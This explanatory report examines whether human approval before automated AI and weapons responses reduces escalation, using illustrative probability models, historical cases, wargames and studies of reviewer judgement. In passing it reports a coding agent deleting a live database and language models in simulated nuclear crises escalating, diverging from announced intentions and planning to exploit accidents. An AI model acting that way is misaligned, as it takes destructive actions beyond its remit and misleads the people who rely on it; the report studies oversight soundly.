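# Requiring human approval before automated AI responses, and whether one side can do it alone

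## What is an automated response, and where can a person be placed in it?

An automated response is an action that a system takes on its own when a set condition, the trigger, occurs. Such responses are much older than modern artificial intelligence (AI). Nuclear reactors shut down by themselves when a safety reading passes its limit, electrical grids disconnect when the current's frequency strays too far, and American stock exchanges stop trading when the market drops too fast. In each case, somebody chose the trigger and the action beforehand, and nobody has to approve the action when the trigger occurs. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes similar mechanisms for AI systems that escape human control.

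AI widens the range of possible automated responses. A fixed threshold can only detect that a number is too high, whereas a trained model can analyze log files, images or radio signals, estimate whether an attack is under way, and choose among several responses. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) consider how automated replies to cyber attacks, or volatile encounters between unmanned vehicles in the air or under water, could in effect let a machine decide to start an armed conflict.

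One remedy is to add a human decision point, a step at which the system takes no further action until an authorised person approves. Whether this is a good idea depends on whether the pause helps, given that the threat continues in the meantime, and whether one side can adopt it alone while its rival's systems still respond at machine speed. The rival may be another state or another company that develops AI.

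Slowing a response differs from pacing, which means slowing the development of AI. A developer that paces its work builds more capable systems later than it could have. A state or company that requires approval before a response can still develop AI at full speed, and delays only particular actions, usually by minutes or hours. Evidence about pacing therefore applies to the approval of responses only by analogy.

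### One alarm, from detection to effect

Suppose a company's monitoring software detects, at three in the morning, that a computer in the accounts department is sending large files to an unfamiliar server abroad. Assessment follows detection, because the transfer may be theft or an unannounced backup. The software then chooses a response, such as cutting the computer off from the network. Authorisation for that response comes either from a rule that an administrator wrote months ago or from a person at the time. The action is a command to the network equipment. Its effect is that the transfer stops and the thief, if there is one, learns that the company has noticed.

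A person in this sequence adds time mainly at authorisation, but a careful reviewer also repeats the assessment. For systems that need approval, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) includes the delay before approval as one measure. For systems that run by themselves and hand over to a person when something goes wrong, its measures include the time until the person acknowledges the alarm, the time until that person is competently in control, and what the system did in between. It can take many minutes after acknowledging an alarm to understand it.

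Gruetzemacher's framework covers much the same sequence but gives no durations, which would vary enormously between systems. Invented numbers can show the proportions. Suppose the software gets from detection to action in two seconds, and that the engineer on call needs four minutes to wake up and log in, six to work out what is happening and one to decide. If the computer sends out ten megabytes a second, the automatic response loses about 20 megabytes and the response with approval loses about 6.6 gigabytes. Nearly all of the difference comes from the time the engineer needs to log in and understand the situation, so faster software would hardly reduce it.

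The engineer may also have other alarms to deal with. In *The Accelerated Swivel Chair*, an opinion piece about company software, Bhasker (2026) says current AI systems produce thousands of recommendations, alerts, summaries and decisions an hour. If a thousand of these an hour needed approval, at one minute each, the company would need seventeen people approving without a break. With fewer people, a queue would form, and the length of the pause would depend more on the queue than on how fast anyone thinks. Gruetzemacher notes that, at the extreme, some losses of control could run their course faster than any human decision cycle.

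### Containment and countermeasures

Cutting off the accounts computer is containment, which means isolating, limiting or shutting down a system, usually one's own. Armed forces build containment into weapons too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short guide for members of the US Congress, American policy requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or request instructions from its operator.

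The company could instead attack the server abroad, for instance by flooding it with traffic until it fails. That would be a countermeasure, a response that acts on another party's systems, forces or interests. International lawyers use the word only for an otherwise unlawful act that one state takes in response to another's unlawful act. A military example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds enemy radar transmitters and destroys them without further instruction.

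Containment and countermeasures differ in who bears the consequences, and the location of the switch can mislead. A bank that permanently blocks a customer's account changes nothing outside its own computers, but the customer loses access to the money, so the block is a countermeasure. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling AI systems inside companies, includes this case among the actions that should wait for a person. Large-scale containment blurs the line further, because a government could contain an AI system and act against another country with the same command. Gruetzemacher's most drastic measures include shutting down power supplies, which he expects would affect billions of people, and he accepts that stopping a runaway AI system might mean violating other countries' sovereignty.

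### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human involvement come from weapons policy, especially the US Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, but they can be applied to responses in general. With a human in the loop, a person must approve before the system acts, so the accounts computer stays connected until the engineer agrees to isolate it. With a human on the loop, the system acts and a person may stop it, so the computer goes offline at once and the engineer is free to reconnect it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody supervises the individual decision, so the computer could go offline while everyone is asleep.

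The directive defines these categories but does not ban any of them. It excludes cyber capabilities, so it does not cover an automated response to a computer attack. Its definitions may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days.

The usefulness of on-the-loop supervision depends on how much time the supervisor has to correct a mistake. If the engineer can reconnect the computer the next morning, little is lost. If the system has fired an interceptor that arrives in eight seconds, the supervisor can only watch. *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) divides human control more finely, into five levels. At the first, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second, a program offers a list of targets and a person chooses from it. At the third, the program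 selects a target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the program selects a target and a person has a restricted time to veto it. At the fifth, no person takes part. If nobody answers, the attack does not happen at the third level but goes ahead at the fourth.

Where a system sits on this scale depends on its operating instructions as well as its engineering. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission by itself, and has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. In the field, an operator must still decide whether to engage each potential target, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, which relies on a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive. The owner of such a drone could move the person from in the loop to on the loop by changing an instruction. A human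 decision point is therefore easy to add, but also easy to remove when a crisis starts or a policy changes. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, quotes revised American targeting doctrine on an expected move from humans who initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

### Approval in advance

A person can also approve a bounded class of actions before anything has happened, which is called pre-authorisation. The system may then take those actions at once. For example, the company might let its software isolate any office computer for up to an hour if that computer sends more than a gigabyte to an unknown server at night. With case-by-case approval, a person decides on each action before the system takes it.

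In practice designers combine the two. AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. In the common arrangement, described in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), the agent checks each action against a list of forbidden actions, then against a list of permitted ones, and refers anything on neither list to a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts actions by how easily someone can undo them. The agent can search without notifying the user. It can change a file but must notify the user, who can reverse the change. It needs explicit approval to delete data or send money. A single system can thus have a person out of the loop for some actions, on the loop for others, and in the loop for the rest.

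*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in use. Fifteen asked for approval while they ran, fourteen let users write rules in advance, and sixteen let users set boundaries such as permitted folders. At least eight therefore combined written rules with case-by-case approval. No system relied on a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe.

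Pre-authorisation lets a person think about the rule calmly in advance, so approval does not delay the response. But the person approves a description, and the situation may no longer fit it when the response happens. In a military example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the approval still covers searching for each tank separately. A careful pre-authorisation would have to state when it lapses as well as what it permits.

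Permissions also tend to grow. Wang and colleagues describe how users click "always allow" to stop repeated questions, and how nothing later narrows the permission. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database, which they attribute to settings that gave the agent far more access than its task needed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that designers consider automatic approval for any type of action that users always approve. That is reasonable for saving files, but for countermeasures it would turn a run of approvals in quiet times into a standing permission for the next crisis, when the circumstances may be quite different.

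### Designing the decision point

If a response must wait for a person's approval, the designer must first decide who that person is. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* separates an agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to allow it, and people of different ranks can hold that authority. Gruetzemacher proposes that each harsher measure against a hostile AI system require approval from a higher level, up to the highest political authority for shutting down critical infrastructure. Senior people can weigh consequences that an engineer on night duty cannot, but they are harder to reach and usually know less about the system. A company could sensibly let the engineer isolate a computer but require a director's approval for any attack on somebody else's server.

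The information the approver sees matters as much. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends showing the proposed action, the agent's reasons for it, what will change, and how to undo it. Approving a countermeasure requires more, especially the evidence about who is behind the attack, since striking the wrong party creates a new opponent. Bhasker objects that the machine works across thousands of data points while the reviewer gets a summary, and that nobody can verify a conclusion from its summary. The objection is strongest when the same model produces both the recommendation and the summary, because an error in one will probably recur in the other. Direct access to the underlying records would help, but reviewing them would take more time.

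The third choice is how long the approver has to decide. The deadline has to leave enough time to understand the case but fall before the response becomes useless. For some threats, no deadline can do both. If understanding the evidence takes ten minutes and the deadline is thirty seconds, the person can only guess or trust the machine, and the approval is a formality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* treats a system with such approvals as more autonomous than it is labeled.

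### What happens if nobody answers

Every decision point needs a rule for what happens when no one answers, because people sleep, networks fail, and attackers cut communications. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, a request that times out is either cancelled or held. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also allows the system to ask again or proceed with a safe default. A request can also be passed up the chain. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes such a rule for buying and fielding anti-drone equipment (not for firing it), under which the applicant must notify the office of the secretary if an official has not replied within 30 days. Passing a request up only postpones the problem, though, because the last person in the chain may not answer either.

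If the person asked to approve a response doesn't answer, the system either takes no action or acts anyway. If it takes no action, the response requires approval, which is Sharkey's third level. If it acts anyway, the person has only a veto with a deadline, which is his fourth level, even if the step looks like approval.

How often the system acts depends on what happens when the person doesn't answer. Let *p* be the probability that the person answers in time, and *q* the probability that an answer given in time is yes. If silence means no action, the system acts with probability *pq*. If silence means action, it acts with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*). The difference is 1 − *p*, the probability that the person does not answer in time. With *p* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.5, the first system acts in 30% of cases and the second in 70%, even though the same person is judging the same evidence. As *p*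 approaches zero, the first system almost never acts and the second almost always does.

An opponent who can influence *p*, by jamming a radio link or flooding the reviewer with false alarms, can therefore push either system towards its default. The pre-2023 version of the Department of Defense's directive required a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle to select no new targets after losing contact with its operator, so jamming could stop further attacks but not start one.

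For containment, the cautious default may be the opposite. Gruetzemacher wants automatic safety cut-outs to disconnect the AI system if the cut-outs themselves are compromised, because continued operation is the greater danger. He adds in a footnote that if nobody can reach the people who control critical infrastructure during an extreme incident, protocols might have to shut it down without their order. Mistakenly disconnecting one office computer does little harm, and the harm ends when someone reconnects it. But a countermeasure that followed the same rule would attack another party because an officer on one's own side could not be reached.

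## How do two automatic responders escalate, and what does a pause on one side change?

If a party hit by a mistaken countermeasure has its own automatic system, that system detects a real attack and strikes back. The first side's system, which initially responded to a false alarm, now detects a real attack too and responds again. This is an escalation chain, in which each side's response triggers the other's next one. The chain can continue even if both systems work correctly after the first error.

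A reported American programme shows how such a chain could start. In 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), told the magazine Wired about a planned system called MonsterMind. According to the passage quoted in *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (Schneier, 2014), the software would look for traffic patterns that indicated a foreign cyber attack and block the attack from entering the country, as older programs had done for decades. It would also "automatically fire back, with no human involvement", which in this report's terms would have added a countermeasure to containment.

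Snowden's main worry about MonsterMind was that it would hit the wrong party, because attackers often route their traffic through other countries. In The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, he imagines somebody in China disguising an attack as Russian: "And then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital." The evidence for the programme is thin. It rests on Snowden's account, Zetter (2014) called the details scant, and the NSA declined to discuss specifics. If MonsterMind had worked as described and Russia had built something similar, the Russian system would have detected an American attack on the hospital and struck back, and MonsterMind would have responded, without any further action by the person in China.

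Some writers call a very fast version of this a "flash war", after the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs helped drive American share prices down within minutes. *Preventing a flash war*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, explains that a system built to maximise the chance of winning may select escalation as its best next move even when it is working properly, although both sides end up worse off if both escalate. The American think tank CNAS (2021) adds that if combat becomes too fast for people to keep up with, they may lose control of escalation and find it harder to end the war.

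This is an argument by analogy, and the historical record is more reassuring. In *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green distinguish accidental escalation, where a state commits an escalatory act without meaning to, from inadvertent escalation, where it acts on purpose but unknowingly crosses the other side's red line. They know of no accidental war and write that accidents have often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation. However, people presumably decided how to reply to most of those accidents, and two automatic responders would remove that check.

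### A model of the chain

A small model shows what happens if one side puts the check back. It is only illustrative, and its probabilities are invented.

Suppose that sides A and B both respond automatically, that A starts with a false response, and that each response provokes another with probability 0.9. The first response is certain, the second has probability 0.9, the third 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and so on. The average number of responses is the sum of these probabilities:

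1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

Now B adds a human decision point, where a person stops 80% of unwarranted responses. The probability that B answers A falls to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, while A still answers B with probability 0.9. A round, meaning one action by A and B's possible reply, contains 1 + 0.18 = 1.18 responses on average. Another round follows with probability 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.162, so the average chain is 1.18/(1 − 0.162) = 1.41 responses. In general, if A answers B with probability *a* and B answers A with probability *b*, a chain that A begins has an average length of (1 + *b*)/(1 − *ab*).

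If A adds an equally good reviewer, both probabilities are 0.18 and the average falls to 1/(1 − 0.18) = 1.22.

| Who reviews responses | Average responses, once A has made a false one | Chance that the chain reaches ten responses |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 39% |
| A person on side B only | 1.41 | about 1 in 8,000 |
| A person on each side | 1.22 | about 1 in 5 million |

Human approval on B's side alone removes 8.59 responses from the average chain, and approval on both sides would remove 8.78, so one side acting alone gets about 98% of the benefit. Because the responses alternate and A's system needs something to respond to, the chain can't get past its first step without B's approval, and it needs that approval again at every second step.

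B's reviewer stops four out of five of B's own false alarms before B responds. With the reviewer in place, a false alarm on B's side leads to an average of 0.45 responses in total, including A's. The reviewer can't prevent A's first false response.

The result doesn't depend much on the assumption that a reviewer stops 80% of unwarranted responses. If reviewers stop only half, the average falls to 2.44 responses with a reviewer on one side and 1.82 with reviewers on both. The result depends more on the 0.9 probability that one response provokes another. If that probability were 0.3, two automatic systems would average 1.43 responses, and a reviewer would have little to prevent.

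The calculation also assumes that the reviewer judges each response afresh. In a real crisis, someone who has accepted a false story once will probably accept it again. In the extreme case, the reviewer spots the error in 80% of crises and approves nothing, but believes it in the other 20% and approves everything. The average chain is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 responses, still far below ten. But the chance of reaching ten responses is nearly 8%, compared with 1 in 8,000 if each judgment were independent. This is a serious weakness if later responses do more damage than earlier ones, and B could reduce it by having a different person review each new response.

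### Delay without judgement

A reviewer who never rejects a response can still slow the exchange. Suppose the person approves everything but takes ten minutes each time. The chain again averages ten responses. B makes the second, fourth, sixth and so on, so the average number of approvals is 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.7. At ten minutes each, the approvals lengthen the exchange to about 47 minutes on average. Two automatic systems that took two seconds per response would finish in about 20 seconds.

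In forty-seven minutes, one government could telephone the other, or analysts could find out that the original attack came from somewhere else. If each ten-minute wait gave the parties a one-in-four chance of ending the exchange by talking, B's probability of responding would fall from 0.9 to 0.675, and the average chain would shrink from 10 responses to 4.3. Delay can therefore prevent responses even when the reviewer exercises no judgement, as long as someone uses the time to talk or investigate.

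An essay in The Forge, an Australian Defence publication, credits slower human decisions with leaving room for restraint and diplomacy in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Able Archer incident of 1983 and the Kargil conflict of 1999. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone, President Trump ordered a strike and cancelled it less than an hour before it was due. The United States instead carried out cyber attacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries, so the time between the order and the planned strike led to a milder response rather than none.

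The same essay describes an escalation that human decisions did not stop. In February 2018 an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace, and Israel shot it down. Israeli leaders decided this was not enough of a deterrent and attacked the airbase that had launched the drone. During that raid Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16. Israel then struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange ended when Russia intervened. People had approved at least the main Israeli steps, but events moved slowly enough for an outsider to intervene.

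Some threats leave no such interval. NDU Press (2018), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, published a fictional scenario in which Chinese leaders authorise a strike at 5:20 a.m. that a machine has already planned. Seven seconds later, an American system warns that hypersonic missiles will reach the Philippines in 73 seconds and recommends a limited nuclear strike. By 6:24, millions are dead. The leaders' approval is little more than a formality in the story, though the story is not evidence of what would happen.

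### Does a one-sided pause only postpone escalation?

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that without effective means to halt escalation on all sides, human involvement "may only delay rather than prevent battlefield escalation".

In the model, the objection holds only if the reviewer approves everything and nobody uses the time the pause provides. Once the reviewer stops some unwarranted responses, the chain gets shorter, even though A has changed nothing. So, at least for a chain that started with a false alarm, the number of sides with a reviewer matters much less than the objection implies, and less than how good B's reviewer is.

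The Center also gives a reason to doubt the reviewer. In its hypothetical scenario, commanders receive a warning that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land along the Polish-Lithuanian border. They have minutes to respond and can't verify the report, so they may rely entirely on the machine's judgement. If such decisions are made that way, B's probability of responding stays near 0.9 and the objection holds. But it is then an objection to hurried approval, and would apply just as much if both sides required approval.

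The Center adds that human intervention might make escalation worse, and this can happen in the model too. B's automatic system does not respond to one provocation in ten. If a nervous officer instead orders a reply to every provocation, the average chain doubles from 10 responses to 20.

The Center proposes a military version of the circuit breakers that halt trading in volatile markets. A treaty would require every side's systems to scale back offensive action once a measure of escalation passed a set limit. The Center acknowledges that nobody controls a battlefield the way a stock exchange controls its market, and that an aggressor might keep its actions just below the limit. It would accept some short-term tactical defeats for the defender to keep a skirmish from becoming a war.

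### The RAND wargame

Research on actual behaviour in such a crisis is scarce, because no two states have fought with large numbers of autonomous systems under these conditions. The most relevant evidence is a wargame in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory report by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues for RAND, an American research institute. As Wong explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the game is set in a future East Asia where China is the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and everyone has AI and autonomous systems. The researchers wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed would lead to equally fast escalation.

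Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounts the moves. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyber attack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI decision-support system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous, and China only watched.

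China next tried a blockade, and its AI sent a single destroyer to close a single Japanese port. The American players saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. Japan and the United States decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets, which withdrew with some damage and casualties. China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

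RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, and Wong said the machines escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". But the moves do not look much like the chain in the model, because there was no false alarm at the start. Each side acted on purpose and misjudged how the other would react, which is inadvertent escalation as Horowitz and colleagues use the term. The first deadly step also came from Japan and the United States, the side that relied mainly on human decisions, and a human decision point doesn't stop a response that the person considers justified.

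The game also suggests that the probability of a response changes as a crisis develops. Chinese players may have thought it low-risk to destroy unmanned ships and aircraft because nobody would die. The first deaths, in Wong's words, "really raised the temperature". In Erik Lin-Greenberg's wargames, which The Forge summarises, players also retaliated less aggressively for the loss of a drone than for a crewed aircraft. A constant response probability of 0.9 is therefore probably too high for the early exchanges between machines and could be too low once people have died, which is a reason to put a human decision early in the chain.

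RAND attributed the outcome partly to who made the decisions and who was exposed to attack. It considers escalation least likely when people decide and mostly machines are in harm's way, as was roughly the case for Japan and the United States, and most likely when machines decide and people are in harm's way, as on the Chinese side. However, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, the more cautious arrangement left Japan and the United States in a passive position and let China lead in determining when to escalate.

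One game can reveal a sequence of events that its designers had not thought of, but not how often that sequence would occur or whether machine speed caused it. Showing that would require comparable games in which people made all the decisions. The Foundation also warns that wargames depend on their participants. Other researchers have used stronger designs. In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies ran crisis games as a randomised trial, varying what experienced players knew about a rival's use of AI (*Algorithmic Stability*). *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with simulated players run by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. A similar trial could give one team a human decision point and leave its opponent automatic.

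### When restraint does not end the exchange

In the model, A acts only when B provokes it. If A instead acts again with probability 0.9 after each of its actions, whether or not B replies, it acts ten times on average. B replies nine times without a reviewer, and 1.8 times with one who still stops 80% of replies. The reviewer reduces the total from 19 actions to 11.8, but B suffers just as many attacks. A reviewer who noticed this would presumably, and rightly, start approving replies.

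In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird, one of Wong's co-authors, describes how a system might come to behave this way. A state might reduce its operations to signal restraint or make room for negotiation, but an opponent's weapons, programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity, might respond to the lull by attacking harder. B's pause would then make A's next attack more likely. Whether this happens depends on A's programming, which B usually can't inspect.

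Human opponents can draw the same conclusion from restraint. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a simulated Taiwan crisis in which a human team and an AI each played the American National Security Council. China invaded Taiwan when it faced the AI, which acted cautiously, and backed down against the human team, which was more aggressive, especially early on. Two plays of a game are weak evidence, and because the cautious side was the machine, the result concerns restraint rather than human approval itself. The human team had also held back by deciding not to use force to defend the islands of Kinmen and Matsu. But it sent clear signals by escorting ships through the Chinese blockade and telling China that it regarded an attack on an American satellite as an act of war.

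While its reviewer examines the evidence, B can also tell A that it has detected the action, is checking who was responsible, and can still respond. This might help with human leaders who would otherwise see the delay as weakness. It would have no effect on an automatic system that cannot receive the message.

Finally, A may be attacking on purpose. A reply is then warranted, and a shorter chain is not necessarily better, since the shortest chain is a successful attack that B never answers. The relevant measure is the damage A can do in the ten minutes B's reviewer takes to decide.

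## Does the person at the decision point judge well enough to help?

The model of the escalation chain assumed a reviewer who stops 80% of unwarranted responses. Someone who refused 80% of requests at random would do the same, but would also stop 80% of responses to real attacks. Human approval adds judgement only if the person refuses responses to false alarms at a higher rate than responses to real attacks. To do that, the person needs evidence beyond the alarm itself and must be willing and able to use it.

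People misjudge machine recommendations in two opposite ways. They tend to accept them despite evidence against them (automation bias), or to reject them even when the machine is more reliable than their own judgement (algorithm aversion). Military history has examples of both, and one famous case of a person judging correctly.

### Petrov, the Patriot crews and the Vincennes

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre of Oko, the Soviet satellite system for detecting missile launches. The system reported that the United States had launched one intercontinental missile, then four more. Protocol required Petrov to pass the warning up the chain of command immediately. He suspected a false alarm and waited for other evidence of an attack, which never came. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warnings.

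Petrov later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles. Ground radar, which didn't depend on the satellites, showed nothing. A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the two countries, so he had minutes rather than seconds to decide, although every minute he waited left his superiors with less time. He could refuse to pass on the warning only by disobeying his orders. He had no power to launch anything himself, and nobody can know what his superiors would have done if he had passed the warning on.

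During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and the equipment that tells friend from foe, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. The system classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on radar, and the aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic query. According to the British military inquiry, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. It also concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

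The Patriot crew could have held their fire, but as far as they knew, a missile would then have hit them. Petrov faced no such immediate danger by waiting. He also had a second source of evidence that could contradict the first. The Patriot crew's second source, the electronic query, failed in a way that seemed to confirm the error.

The crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Greater distrust of the machine, which might have saved the Tornado, would therefore not have saved the airliner.

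### The aircraft experiments

Incidents like these become famous because of how they ended, so they don't show how often people judge correctly. Experiments can measure this, at least for simple tasks. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided, from the shape of its wings and tail, whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds for each of ten rounds. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether the adviser had finished its testing and training.

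Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the probability of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little familiarity makes people overconfident in AI, and that they learn its limits as they become more familiar with it. Participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, which hid more of the aircraft and allowed less time.

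Changing an answer could be right, though, because the advice was correct about half the time. The 2026 study separates good changes from bad ones. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the picture against a guide.

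The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. By this measure, automation bias was fairly rare, and less than half as common among cadets as among the public.

Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as a sign that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias. This figure is probably misleading, because it seems to count cadets who answered correctly, received matching AI advice and kept their answer as rejecting correct advice. The cadets did five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about four-ninths of them, which makes about 524 trials, close to the published total of 516. If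 the total included only trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet, as the description of the method implies, it would be about half as large.

The published counts still allow a rough estimate of how well each group told good advice from bad. Cadets got 77% of the practice questions right and the public 52%, barely better than chance. The estimate assumes that each group was as accurate in the easier rounds, before seeing any advice, as it was in practice. On that assumption, when the AI was wrong, 23% of cadets would have made the same mistake without advice and another 8% adopted it, so 31% ended up agreeing with the AI. The same calculation gives the other figures.

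| Estimated share who ended up agreeing with the AI | When it was wrong | When it was right |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 31% | 88% |
| Matched public | 66% | 62% |

On this estimate, the cadets exercised real judgement, while the public exercised none and agreed with the AI about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In both groups, more errors came from people who could not identify the aircraft than from people who gave up a correct answer because the AI disagreed. Warning reviewers about automation bias would do little to help those who can't do the task themselves.

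A reviewer who let through 31% of false alarms, as the cadets did, would stop the other 69%. That is somewhat less than the 80% in the chain model, but enough to reduce the model's average chain from ten responses to 1.7. However, the same reviewer would refuse 12% of warranted responses.

Real reviewers are at a disadvantage compared with the cadets. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas a reviewer usually sees the alarm first. The cadets also worked with an AI that was wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which concluded that people make more errors of this kind when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If that also applies to alarms, reviewers will be least prepared for errors by the most reliable systems.

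Kahn and colleagues suspect the cadets did better because of their military and AI training, but say they cannot prove it. Only 45% of the invited cadets completed the survey, and the public had answered three years earlier. Encouragingly, the cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of cases) than when it was still in training (4.6%). The matched public made almost no distinction between the two.

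Even a skilled person can be worse than the machine. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) points out that US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. She argues that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense of security. Her example is strongest for fast physical tasks that engineers have tested many times. Nobody can run such tests on a decision about whether a foreign government has really attacked.

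### Would a machine be more restrained?

The reviewer only needs to judge better than whatever would decide otherwise. One way to compare them is to put language models in charge of simulated crises. The early results, from models that are now long out of date, were unfavourable to the models. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. In the 2024 comparison with national security experts mentioned earlier, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

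More recent models differ a great deal from one another. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Payne and Alloui-Cros of almost 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In this game each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with hostile ones and lost badly.

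Payne then had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent stepped back only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

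In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they belonged to. Still, a model that seems cautious in unhurried tests may behave differently when time runs out, which matters for anyone who wants a second AI to approve the first one's responses.

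The game also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more aggressive one and telling only that player. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had escalated a less extreme choice. Gemini chose it once on purpose. Some models planned to exploit their own accidents because these might make them look reckless to the opponent. Like the opponent, a human reviewer on the receiving side would have trouble telling an accidental attack from a deliberate one unless the other side explained it and was believed.

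None of this shows that real leaders would have done better. No human players took part in Payne's games, so there is no human figure to compare with the 95%. The states were fictional, the rules rewarded winning, and in at least one scenario the player was told that the opportunity might not come again. Payne suggests that the models lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Human players in a wargame presumably lack much of it too, because their families are safe whatever they decide. Payne also says the nuclear taboo among people may be weaker than it looks, because perhaps no crisis in eighty years has tested it hard enough.

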